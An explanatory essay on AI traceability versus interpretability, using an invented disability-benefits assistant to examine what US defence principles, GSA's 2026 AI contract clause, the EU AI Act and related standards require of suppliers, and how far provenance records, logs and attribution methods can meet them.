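# Can interpretability research deliver the traceability that procurement rules demand?

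## What do traceability and interpretability mean?

Traceability and interpretability both concern how an AI system came to do what it did. A system is traceable when people can follow its data, development, changes and actions through records. Public buyers ask for traceability. The US Department of Defense lists "traceable" among its ethical principles for AI, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model's inputs, training data and internal computation produce its outputs.

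People who work with AI often conflate traceability and interpretability. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study that draws on practitioners' accounts, treats the ability to reconstruct a system's decisions and the ability to understand the system as a whole as one dimension, on the ground that both depend on the same organisational competence. But one participant complained that colleagues copied AI-generated content into their work without recording its source, a problem that better understanding of the model would not have solved.

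### A refused claim

In an invented example, a benefits agency buys an assistant that recommends whether to grant disability claims. One firm, the supplier, trained the underlying language model. A second firm, the integrator, adjusted that model on several thousand of the agency's past decisions, connected it to the agency's rulebook and sold the agency the result. When a caseworker opens a claim, the assistant reads the claim form, the medical report and the employer's letter, retrieves the rules that seem to apply, and returns a recommendation with a short summary of its reasoning. The caseworker then decides. In March, the assistant recommends refusing a claim from a warehouse worker with a back injury. The caseworker agrees, but an appeal panel later finds that the worker met every condition.

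The agency calls in an auditor, who asks:

1. Where did the model and its data come from?
2. How did the two firms build the product, and what have they changed since?
3. What did it do that day?
4. Why did it recommend refusal?

Provenance is the origin and history of data, code or a model, including who made it, what they made it from, and what they changed. For the refused claim, that means the exact release of the supplier's model, the sources of the text it was trained on, and the years and offices the past decisions came from. *Decision Provenance* (2018) applies the idea to data flowing between connected systems. Under that approach, provenance also includes the path of one medical report from the clinic's software to the assistant.

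The development record documents how the firms designed, trained, tested, approved and changed the product. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out that model cards, the fact sheets that suppliers publish about a model, describe it at a single moment, and that the tools engineers use to track training runs often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. If the integrator rewrote the assistant's standing instructions two weeks before the claim, the auditor wants the new wording and the name of the person who approved its release.

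An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and returned in use. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar, made-up case in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many real deployments, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

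Keeping a log does not guarantee that it will be useful. *When is logging sufficient* (2025), a digital forensics paper, observes that logging standards prescribe a log's format but rarely what information it should contain. The agency's log could meet such a standard and still omit which passages of the rulebook the assistant retrieved. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) warns that incomplete records may also mislead people about where the fault lies. If the log held only the recommendation and the caseworker's click four seconds later, the refusal would look like the caseworker's carelessness.

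*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) separates development records from event logs. Records *about* a system cover how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, while records *from* a system cover how it functioned. An auditor needs both, because a finding is often a difference between what should have happened and what did.

None of this shows the auditor why the assistant recommended refusal. For that, the auditor needs an explanation, which is an account of why a system gave a particular output. Interpretability research aims to produce such explanations.

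### From engineering practice to accountability

Software engineers wanted traceability decades before anyone asked for it in AI. Harrington and Rondeau (1993) wrote a thesis on it at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *An Investigation of Requirements Traceability to Support Systems Development*. *SAM Not Yet Another Metamodel* (2021) quotes the standard glossary of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish relationships between the products of development, especially where one product precedes or governs another. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, cites a more demanding definition from a report on configuration management: the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing".

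NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the space agency's software projects, requires project managers to keep such links in both directions. The usual tool is a table called a traceability matrix. A row might start with the requirement that a spacecraft land safely on its own, followed by the design element that meets the requirement, the code module that carries out the design, and the simulated landing that tests the code. An empty cell shows that a requirement hasn't been built or tested. Reading the row from right to left reveals any design or code with no requirement behind it, which NASA calls an "orphan." The team then has to discuss whether the orphan is necessary and, if it is, add the missing requirement. When a requirement changes, engineers can also use the matrix to look up which code and tests the change affects.

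Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, made traceability a principle of accountability. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), he drew a set of software requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, and found that practitioners' tools fall short of some of them. Kroll defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, so that the account "explains why a system has particular dynamics or behaviors". In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) report that his conditions for traceability include reproducibility and transparency in the design process, and that the tools include structured logs. They object that the proposal lacks a structured framework that designers could readily use.

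Even when investigators know how a system failed, they still need to ask what its parts were for. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) gives an example that involves no AI, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine in the backup copy of the software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it, and crashed. The active copy, running the same computation, crashed a moment later. The guidance software then received bad data and swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that did not exist, which tore off the boosters and triggered the self-destruct mechanism. This mechanical account is about as complete as anyone could want. But the rocket needed that subroutine only on the ground. The developers had left it running in case of a short delay to the launch, and the inquiry board found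 that nobody had properly analysed what this might lead to. Programmers, testers and managers could each have caught the problem, but the mechanical account alone would not have led an investigator to any of them.

Kroll's definition contains the word "explains", and a buyer could read it as a demand for interpretability. But an earlier paper, *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018), argued that policy should bring out the assumptions and choices behind a system, and its makers' grounds for thinking it adequate, instead of seeking an explanation for each thing it does. Explanations, on this view, risk becoming "just-so" stories that lend credence to a wrong idea. With Kroll's kind of traceability, the auditor of the refused claim could learn how the agency came to be running an assistant capable of this mistake. Perhaps the integrator never tested it on claims in which the doctor and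 the employer disagree. The auditor might never learn what decided this particular claim. The definition that Ojewale and colleagues use also concerns reconstructing which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. So a contract that requires "traceability" without defining it leaves open whether the supplier must explain the single case to the auditor.

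### Inside a language model

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a behaviour to a line of code that somebody wrote for a reason. Most of a language model's behaviour can't be traced to such a line, because it comes from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand.

The supplier sets the model's weights by training it on a very large collection of text, the training data. A program gives the model a passage, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds use examples of good answers. The integrator then adjusts the model on past benefit decisions, which changes the weights in much the same way. The result is a file of numbers in which nobody can look up the rule on back injuries. Kroll argued more generally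 in 2020 that when designers leave the details of a rule to an AI system, the rule doesn't get even the basic scrutiny it would get if engineers and policymakers had written it themselves.

When the assistant is in use, the weights normally stay fixed. Software cuts the claim file into tokens, turns these into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are the activations. They depend on the input, and the computer discards them unless somebody arranges to keep them. At the end comes the model's output, a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

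P(next token | all tokens so far, weights)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A recommendation of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps. The choice of token usually involves chance, so the same claim can lead to a different recommendation on a second run. This is one reason to record generation settings in an event log.

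Researchers have several ways to investigate why such a system produced a given output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups attribution methods by whether they link the output to the input, the training data, or the model's internal components.

*Input attribution* scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. In the simplest version, the auditor deletes the employer's letter from the file and runs the claim again. The letter's score is f(x) − f(x without the letter), where f(x) is the probability of refusal for the whole file x. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part.

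*Training-data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output. Ideally, researchers would retrain the model from scratch without one example, say an old refusal of another warehouse worker, and compare the result with the original. Retraining a large model for every example would cost far too much, so attribution methods approximate the difference. Provenance records can show that the old refusal was in the training set, but not that it affected the output.

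*Mechanistic interpretability* explains a model's behaviour through its internal computation. Researchers form a hypothesis about the role of certain components, such as neurons or layers. They can test it by altering activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour. In the assistant, a circuit might compare the date on a medical report with the cut-off in the rulebook.

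### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Even a convincing explanation can be unfaithful. Suppose the assistant's summary gives an out-of-date medical report as the ground for refusal. That is a reasonable ground, and the report may really be out of date. The auditor changes the date to last week, runs the claim again, and the assistant still recommends refusal. This is evidence that the summary is unfaithful, but not proof, because the file may have contained two grounds for refusal, each sufficient alone. Removing one would then change nothing, even though both had contributed to the original recommendation.

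The problem hardly arises with some models. Lima and colleagues contrast transparent models, such as a small linear regression that a person can work through by hand, with post-hoc explanations, which a further technique produces after the decision. In the regression, the calculation is the explanation. A language model is far too large to work through by hand, and even an accurate post-hoc explanation of it may give little detail. Lima and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's criticism that saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that played a major role in a classification but do not describe how the model processed them. Similarly, an auditor who saw a high attribution score on the medical report would know that the report mattered, but not whether the assistant misread the date or read it correctly and applied the wrong rule.

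Records also have to be faithful, in a different sense. Kroll asks in the 2020 chapter that they capture what a system did, that nobody can alter them before the review, and that the overseer can verify both independently. A log could meet all these conditions without explaining the decision. If the agency had kept every token of the claim, every setting and every activation, the auditor could replay the refusal exactly but still not know the reason for it, because the record would consist of billions of numbers. Kroll compares this to human bureaucracies, where an account of an official's decision in terms of neurons would be too complex to be meaningful. Bureaucracies rely on selective justifications instead.

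A decision can also be interpretable without being traceable. A researcher with a copy of the weights and the claim file might explain very well why the model refuses that claim, without knowing who trained it, who approved it or whether it was the model in service in March. Azarang describes a real delivery pipeline that approved a release although the identity field was empty in all fourteen of its evidence records. The only remaining identifier named a slot in the running system and was the same for two different releases. The developers fixed the fault within a week, but if a disputed decision had been made in that time, investigators relying on those records could have explained the wrong release.

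Sometimes an explanation makes sense only once you know the provenance of the data. Kroll recounts that researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the models rated patients with asthma as lower risk. "This patient has asthma" would have been a faithful explanation of a low score. Doctors objected that asthma makes pneumonia far more dangerous. The hospital had a rule of sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where closer treatment improved their chances, and the training data recorded the good outcomes. The models had learned this pattern, but finding the reason for it required asking how the hospital treated its patients.

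## What do procurement and assurance documents ask a supplier to show?

The agency that bought the disability assistant would probably have taken its traceability rules from a department's principles, a standard contract clause or a statute. Most such texts call for suppliers to provide records of where a system came from and how it was built, and several also call for event logs. Requirements to explain why a system gave a particular output are rarer and much less precise.

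### The US defence principle

In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, proposed five ethical principles for military AI in its *AI Principles*. The "traceable" principle called for an engineering discipline advanced enough that "technical experts" would have an appropriate understanding of the Department of Defense's AI systems. When the department adopted the five principles in February 2020, it changed "technical experts" to "relevant personnel". It repeated the adopted text in a memorandum to its senior leaders (Department of Defense, 2021).

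The new wording widens the audience, since a contracting officer, a commander or a supply clerk could each be relevant to some system. An explanation that satisfies an engineer might mean nothing to them. The new wording also applies the requirement to each product rather than to the engineering discipline as a whole. The department could have met the board's version by employing good engineers, but the adopted version requires somebody to understand each tool it deploys. The memorandum applies the principles to AI "of any scale", in business offices as well as in combat. Neither text defines who counts as relevant or specifies how much understanding is appropriate.

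The second version hardly changed what these people should understand. Both versions list the technology, the development processes and the operational methods, and then name auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation. Data sources are a matter of provenance, and most of the rest belongs in the development record. Neither version includes event logs, so a system could be "traceable" in this sense even if nobody could establish what it did on a given day. Neither includes a duty to explain an output, though a generous reader might find one in the phrase about understanding the technology. But the board can hardly have meant a full account of a model's computation, since it wrote in the same document that "we have no full comprehension of how a machine mind functions".

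The 2021 memorandum gave a new council of officials 150 days to finish a strategy for putting the principles into practice, with actions, metrics and timelines, and 120 days to recommend how to build the principles into AI purchases. The department published the strategy in June 2022 and a Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessments and templates for project teams, in November 2023. Its priorities have since changed. The passage on responsible AI in the department's January 2026 AI strategy is about ideological tuning and suppliers' usage restrictions, and it orders contract language that permits any lawful use. In any case, the principle binds the department's own staff, so a supplier owes the department records only if the contract requires them.

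### The GSA clause: the March 2026 draft

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which other US federal agencies buy goods and services, so a clause it adopts affects many suppliers. It issued a draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is nine pages long and mostly covers protecting government data, but it also contains an unusually detailed traceability requirement.

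Paragraph (e)(3) obliges the contractor to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". If the system reasons in steps, retrieves documents or acts as an agent, it must also summarise the steps from input to output. The summary has to be available in the output, in an audit trail and, where applicable, in the user interface. At a minimum, the system must provide:

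- a summary of its intermediate actions and decision points;
- each decision to route a request to one model instead of another, with the reason;
- its methods of retrieval, with direct links to the sources and relevant excerpts from them.

Other paragraphs bear on traceability without using the word. Sorted under the auditor's questions about the refused claim, the draft's main demands are these:

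| The auditor's question | What the contractor had to provide |
|---|---|
| Where did the model and its data come from? | A list of the AI systems in use, within 30 days of the award; only systems developed and produced in the United States. No item names the sources of training data. |
| How did the firms build the product, and what have they changed since? | Existing documents such as system cards; testing methods; known biases and limitations; 30 days' notice of a new service provider; notice within seven days of finding that a change has made outputs more biased or less truthful |
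| What did it do that day? | Tools for keeping detailed records of all processing of government data; a log of any human access to the data; the summaries, routing decisions and sources under (e)(3) |
| Why did it recommend refusal? | Existing documents on "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters"; the reasons for routing decisions |

Paragraph (e)(3) would have helped the auditor a good deal. The audit trail could have shown that the assistant searched the rulebook after reading the medical report, which passages it retrieved, and which of the supplier's models wrote the recommendation. Ordinary software can record all of this as it happens. Decision points are harder to record, because a model's summary of its reasoning may be unfaithful, and the draft contains no test for this. When routing follows a rule the integrator wrote, such as sending any file over fifty pages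 to a larger model, the log can quote the rule as the reason. When another trained model picks the route, its reasons are no easier to obtain than the assistant's.

The word "logic" in paragraph (e)(6) comes closest to requiring interpretability, but the paragraph covers only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". On its face, it doesn't require anyone to run an experiment or write anything new. A system card that describes how the supplier trained the model, together with a page on how the integrator's software assembles each prompt, would arguably be enough. Those documents would describe the assistant in general but would not explain the warehouse worker's claim.

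GSA gave itself more power to test the product than to inspect its internals. Under paragraph (i), the government may run its own automated benchmarks on the production system at any time, and the contractor must supply the necessary interfaces. An agency could use that access to run files that differ only in the date on the medical report. But the contractor or its service provider keeps ownership of the base model, and no paragraph lets the government inspect the weights or activations.

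Some of these records might also be deleted too early. The draft counts logs as government data, which the contractor must delete when the contract ends unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The agency can export its data first. The draft sets only one minimum period for keeping logs, 90 days after a security incident, and a wrong recommendation is not normally a security incident. If the disability contract had ended between the refusal and the appeal, the auditor would have depended on whatever the agency had exported.

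Paragraph (j) lets the parties to an individual order revise the terms on data rights, privacy, portability and change management. It does not include paragraph (e), which contains the traceability duty, so a contractor could not have negotiated that duty away in an individual order.

### The June draft and the integrators' objection

The second draft followed within months, and GSA invited comments on it until 3 August in a notice of 17 June, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The new version applied where a large language model would process government data. Its duties also had to "flow down" the whole supply chain, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The main contractor must write them into its agreements with model developers, operators,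 integrators and service providers, who may have no contract with the government themselves. GSA also made concessions, including an exception for trade secrets in the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The request for decision logic stayed almost word for word, as did some duty to disclose intermediate steps. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) criticizes both. The coalition, an association of firms that sell commercial products and services to the federal government, objected mainly that GSA had written the clause as if the contractor owned and ran the model. Most contractors only integrate or use models, and they cannot, the coalition wrote, "compel the level of intermediate-step disclosure the proposed clause requires".

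In the disability case, the agency's contract is with the integrator, which uses the model under the supplier's standard terms of service and cannot negotiate them. The integrator has no access to the model's architecture, the provenance of its training data or the supplier's internal tests. GSA said an integrator could show compliance either by passing the clause's duties down to the supplier by contract or by obtaining a signed statement from the supplier that it has carried them out. The coalition replied that the large model companies do not accept such terms from customers or issue such statements for individual contracts. An integrator can document its own work, including its prompts, its checks on the retrieval system and the samples of output it has reviewed.

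The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, raised a related problem with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (PSC, 2026). It called the flowdown duties unworkable for the developers of these models. An integrator that has downloaded the weights may have no one to sign an agreement with.

These associations have an obvious interest in lighter duties, but their description of the supply chain is plausible. If it is right, a term in the agency's contract may bind only the firm that cannot fulfil it. Their objection is weaker where it treats decision logic as information that "resides exclusively with the LLM Developer". Only the developer holds the training records and test results, but even the developer has no record of the reason for the refusal. Somebody would have to look for it by investigating the weights, which the developer does have. Since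 GSA asked only for existing documents, an integrator that lacks access and a developer that lacks an answer could both supply the same system card.

The coalition proposed that contractors should be able to rely on what model companies already publish, such as security certifications and terms of service. That may be reasonable for data protection, but it would be of little use for the refused claim, because a security certificate contains no information about the training data or the cause of an output. The same comments suggest an alternative that is better because GSA has bargaining power that a small integrator lacks. GSA could negotiate terms with the leading model companies itself and give contractors a list of the companies that accept them.

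The June draft also changed the logging requirements in a way that could hinder an auditor more than the disputes over disclosure. To keep contractors' staff from reading government data, GSA required audit logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Government data included the prompts, the documents and the outputs. Such a log could show that the assistant processed a file at 10:42 and returned an answer, but not what the medical report contained or what the assistant recommended. The auditor would need a second record with the contents, which the agency would have to keep itself. The coalition also objected to the logging duty, arguing that where contractors' staff use commercial AI tools in their daily work, every employee would have to log every use.

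### The clause in force since October

GSA issued the final text in memo RGO-2026-01. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes it as a class deviation from the agency's own acquisition regulation, which means it works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it at once. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, also gives 19 October as the date it takes effect.

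The contractors got much of what they wanted. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, and it generally doesn't cover a firm's internal use of AI tools. A contractor must make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor can demonstrate compliance through flowdowns, subcontractors' attestations and documented due diligence. An auditor can use an attestation to identify who is answerable if a statement proves false, but it doesn't include the underlying records.

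GSA also dropped the separate definitions of developer, operator, integrator and service provider, and flowdown now reaches only subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this in the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense as a confidentiality rule, but it creates a problem for traceability. If the integrator runs the supplier's model on its own servers, the supplier never handles a claim file. The supplier therefore seems to fall outside the definition of a subcontractor that *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports, even though it is the only firm that knows what text the model learned from.

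The final clause defines a "Fully Open Model" as one whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets for training, validation and testing are all public. Anybody could examine such a model's training data without the supplier's cooperation. But GSA doesn't require agencies to buy fully open models or give contractors better traceability scores for using them. The clause uses the definition to exempt the makers of these models from having the rules on foreign control passed down to them. Open-weight models, which come without their training data and code, aren't exempt.

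Will reports that contractors must still notify the government within seven days if a material change makes outputs more biased or less truthful, or weakens safeguards. The government keeps its right to run automated assessments of the model and may now suspend the model's use at any time. In a second article, *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) notes that under the clause the government can still request documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA cut the list of principles. The principles come from a 2025 executive order and concern truthfulness and political neutrality.

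It is less clear whether GSA kept paragraph (e)(3). Will's account of the final changes covers scope, flowdown, political neutrality, suspension and liability, but doesn't mention summarised intermediate steps, routing reasons or source attribution. That omission is consistent with either outcome. GSA wrote in the memo that it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison with the earlier draft, so anyone quoting the March wording as a current federal requirement should first find it in RGO-2026-01. The March text is still evidence of what a large buyer thought it could ask for.

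### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a statute, so its requirements apply whether or not a contract includes them. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. If the agency in the example were in the EU, the disability assistant would almost certainly count as high-risk. The integrator would probably be the "provider", the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name, and the agency would be the "deployer".

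Article 12 uses the word traceability more directly than any other part of the Act. A high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime, to ensure "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system that suits its intended use. The logs have to help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after sale, and supervise it in operation. Traceability here means an event log. This is narrower than the US defence principle, which covers data and design, but more demanding in that the defence principle does not cover logs.

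The Act specifies what a log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. That log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. For a benefits assistant, the provider has to work out what is relevant. It could reasonably log the rulebook passages, the model version and the settings, but it could also overlook them. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, normally at least six months, so the logs could be deleted before a long appeal is decided.

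Article 11 and Annex IV deal with the development record. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must draw up technical documentation and then keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. They include:

- the system's purpose and version, and how it relates to earlier versions;
- any pre-trained models or tools from other firms, and how the provider used or modified them;
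- the design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- the provenance and main characteristics of the training data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- test logs and reports, with dates and the signatures of those responsible;
- the changes that the provider makes during the system's life.

This is close to what Kroll meant by traceability, including the reasons and assumptions behind a design. It would have suited the auditor very well. If the integrator never tested the assistant on claims where the doctor and the employer disagree, the test reports should show that.

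Annex IV requires the provider to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". In a conventional benefits program, this would be the decision rule. For a language model, an account of the training method would fit the words but reveal almost nothing about how the model treats back injuries. The annex lists the phrase among the design specifications, beside what the system should optimise for, so a description of the design is a more natural reading than an explanation of the model's internals. Researchers have nonetheless tried to find out whether evidence about circuits could support a file under Annex IV.

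Article 13 requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, who use the system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Knowing that the assistant often misreads handwritten dates can help a caseworker interpret its recommendations, even without an account of what went on inside it. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Because of that qualifier, a provider whose product has no such capability has little to describe.

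Only Article 86 gives the warehouse worker a right to an explanation. Anyone significantly affected by a decision who believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The worker would therefore ask the agency, not the supplier. The agency might reply that a caseworker read an AI recommendation, agreed with it and refused the claim because the medical report was out of date. That reply arguably covers everything the article lists, but it would still be wrong about the cause if the report's date had not affected the assistant's recommendation.

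None of the duties in Articles 11 to 13 yet binds the integrator. They were to apply to listed uses such as benefits from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. It did so through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which the *National Law Review* reported as in force from 27 July. Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, partly solves the integrators' problem by requiring companies that make general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on them, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This puts the duty directly on the model's maker, which GSA tried to reach through a chain of contracts.

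### Other government documents

The White House budget office, whose memos set rules for federal agencies, asks for documents of the same general kind. Its memo M-25-21 requires an impact assessment for certain uses of AI, and GSA's drafts obliged contractors to supply whatever information an agency needed to complete one. Another memo, on the unbiased AI principles, lists the minimum that agencies must request from sellers of language models. According to *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors*, the list starts with an acceptable use policy and model, system or data cards. Agencies can obtain these documents easily because model companies typically write them for all their customers, but the documents contain nothing about a particular claim.

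The UK Ministry of Defence turned its ethical principles for AI into a directive, JSP 936, in 2024. One of these principles, "understanding", resembles the American "traceable", but it requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand the outputs of AI-enabled systems as well as the systems themselves. Designers must build in the means for this. Like the Pentagon, the ministry lets the appropriate level of understanding depend on the context.

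Australia's technical standard for government AI, which the Digital Transformation Agency published in 2025, separates the concepts more than any of these documents. It has separate statements on auditing, version control and explainability, and the explainability statement depends on the use case. An agency following the standard is less likely to accept logs and explanations as substitutes for each other, however complete the logs or persuasive the explanation.

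### What experts could verify

A buyer can write any of these demands into a contract, but it may be impossible to check the supplier's answer. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, examines this problem in two public-sector checklists: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, and the World Economic Forum's AI Procurement in a Box, which officials piloted in the UK and Brazil. Its premise is that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection". The article assumes that the buyer has all the experts it needs, so any gaps it identifies are in the technology rather than the agency's staffing.

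The article sorts the technical criteria into seven groups: training data, monitoring after deployment, explanations of the model as a whole, explanations of individual decisions, the choice of objective, privacy, and the interaction between people and the system. Only the two groups on explanations concern inspection of the model, and much of what their checklists call for lies outside the model's internals. The checklist for explaining the model as a whole calls for expert review and for documents on how the system's components work, what data it learned from and what biases it has. A supplier could meet most of these requirements from its development record.

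The second contains the boldest demand in any of these texts. The World Economic Forum's checklist asks for an account of "exactly how a machine-learning model has arrived at a result". Canada asks for a "meaningful explanation" and, where applicable, for recourse, meaning something the person can do to change the decision. According to the article, the available methods mostly work by comparison. Given a case *x* and a model *f*, software looks for the nearest case *x′* that gets the result the person wants:

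minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = approval

Here *d* measures how far apart two cases are. If a benefit depended only on income and age, the answer might be that the claim would have succeeded if the claimant's income had been £300 lower. This is useful to the claimant, and nobody has to examine the model's internals to find it.

The distance measure *d* is hard to choose. The disability assistant reads letters and reports, and according to the article, text, like images, has no obvious dimensions along which to measure distance. Changing "cannot lift" to "can lift" reverses the medical evidence by altering very few letters, while completely rewording the employer's letter may change nothing important. If heavy lifting and back injuries tend to occur together in past claims, somebody must also decide whether the comparison case may have one without the other. An auditor who chose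 a different *d* could get a different explanation of the same refusal.

For the model as a whole, the article says researchers have some ability to describe parts of neural networks in terms of circuits or in ordinary language, but it lists "openboxing" large models among the problems that need new research. This is an early assessment, since the newest interpretability work it cites dates from 2023. The article considered checks on data and deployed systems more feasible. It said experts could already use proxies to check label quality and dataset balance, and could monitor a deployed system for unusual inputs and outputs once somebody had chosen what to measure.

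The article's assessment of data suggests that records may also be hard to supply. Canada's directive requires that the data be "traceable", and standards exist for reporting what a dataset contains. But an integrator usually starts from a model that another firm has trained, often with little disclosure of the training data. The article leaves open whether experts could check such data through access to the model alone, or whether the supplier would have to disclose something about the data. Copyright disputes may require establishing whether a particular input helped to create a particular output, but the article describes methods for doing this as very immature for anything but small models.

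The article gives another reason for caution about demanding explanations. If a person thinks a COVID test based on the sound of their voice has given the wrong result, learning which features of the voice led to it would help little, but an ordinary laboratory test would settle the matter. In the warehouse worker's case, a new medical assessment by a doctor who had not seen the assistant's recommendation might similarly have corrected the refusal sooner than any explanation of it.

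## Can a buyer check a supplier's account of where a model and its data came from?

A buyer can check quite reliably that a model file is the one its publisher released, and can often find out whether a model descends from a particular public one. Checking what data a model was trained on is much harder. Most large AI companies disclose so little about their training data that buyers have hardly any account to check, and tests that look for traces of the data in the finished model are too weak to make up for the missing disclosure.

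### Datasheets, model cards and bills of materials

In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset describe why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and how they distribute and maintain it. A datasheet for the benefits agency's past decisions might state which offices they came from, which years they cover and who removed the claimants' names. A model card is a similar document for a trained model. People write both for human readers, which becomes a problem as the data grows. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, point out that when a model learns from many sources, it is hard to combine their documents into one usable account, even if each source is thoroughly documented.

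Bills of materials are more structured. Software firms use them to list a product's components, with versions and licences, so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. A bill of materials for AI also covers the model, its datasets, the base model it was built on and its known limitations. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP. Computers can read both, so an agency with two hundred AI products could search all their bills of materials for a withdrawn dataset, provided the suppliers had listed it.

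Many publishers list very little. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used OWASP's software to generate CycloneDX bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The software filled in each bill from the model's public page, then scored its completeness. The mean score was 54 out of 100, and no bill scored above 69. Every bill had the basic identifying fields, but the model-card part averaged under 20%. Only 39% of the bills named a dataset, and only 211 had a substantive description of the model rather than a placeholder.

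The software may have caused some of these gaps. Nearly every bill's metadata had the same two fields and lacked the same three, which is hard to explain by the habits of thousands of separate publishers. The score also measures only whether a field has an entry, not whether the entry is true.

Mahari and colleagues found in 2023 that the licences listed on dataset hosting sites were often missing or wrong. They audited 1,858 datasets that developers commonly used to fine-tune language models and, with the help of legal experts, traced each one to its original source to look for the licence its authors had chosen. The hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different use category from the licence the authors had chosen, often a more permissive one. A bill of materials that copied those entries would have looked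 complete but misled its reader. The audit cut the share of unspecified licences to about 30%, which shows that patient work can repair such records, but it was possible only because the datasets were public.

### What the large companies disclose

An agency is more likely to buy a product built on a large company's model, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index offers the best comparison of these companies. It scores them on 100 indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 41 for 13 companies, down from 58 a year earlier. Changes in the scoring may explain part of the drop, because 55 of the indicators were new and several of the old ones had become stricter.

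The companies scored low on data, averaging 31% on how they acquired their training data and 15% on its properties. Eight of the 13, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored zero on data properties. They did not disclose how much data they used, in which languages or on which subjects, and they gave outsiders neither access to it nor enough detail to replicate it. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. But IBM scored full marks on both groups of data indicators, so withholding this information is at least partly a choice.

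The companies have since replaced most of the models in that edition, but they showed little sign of becoming more forthcoming. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% in 2024.

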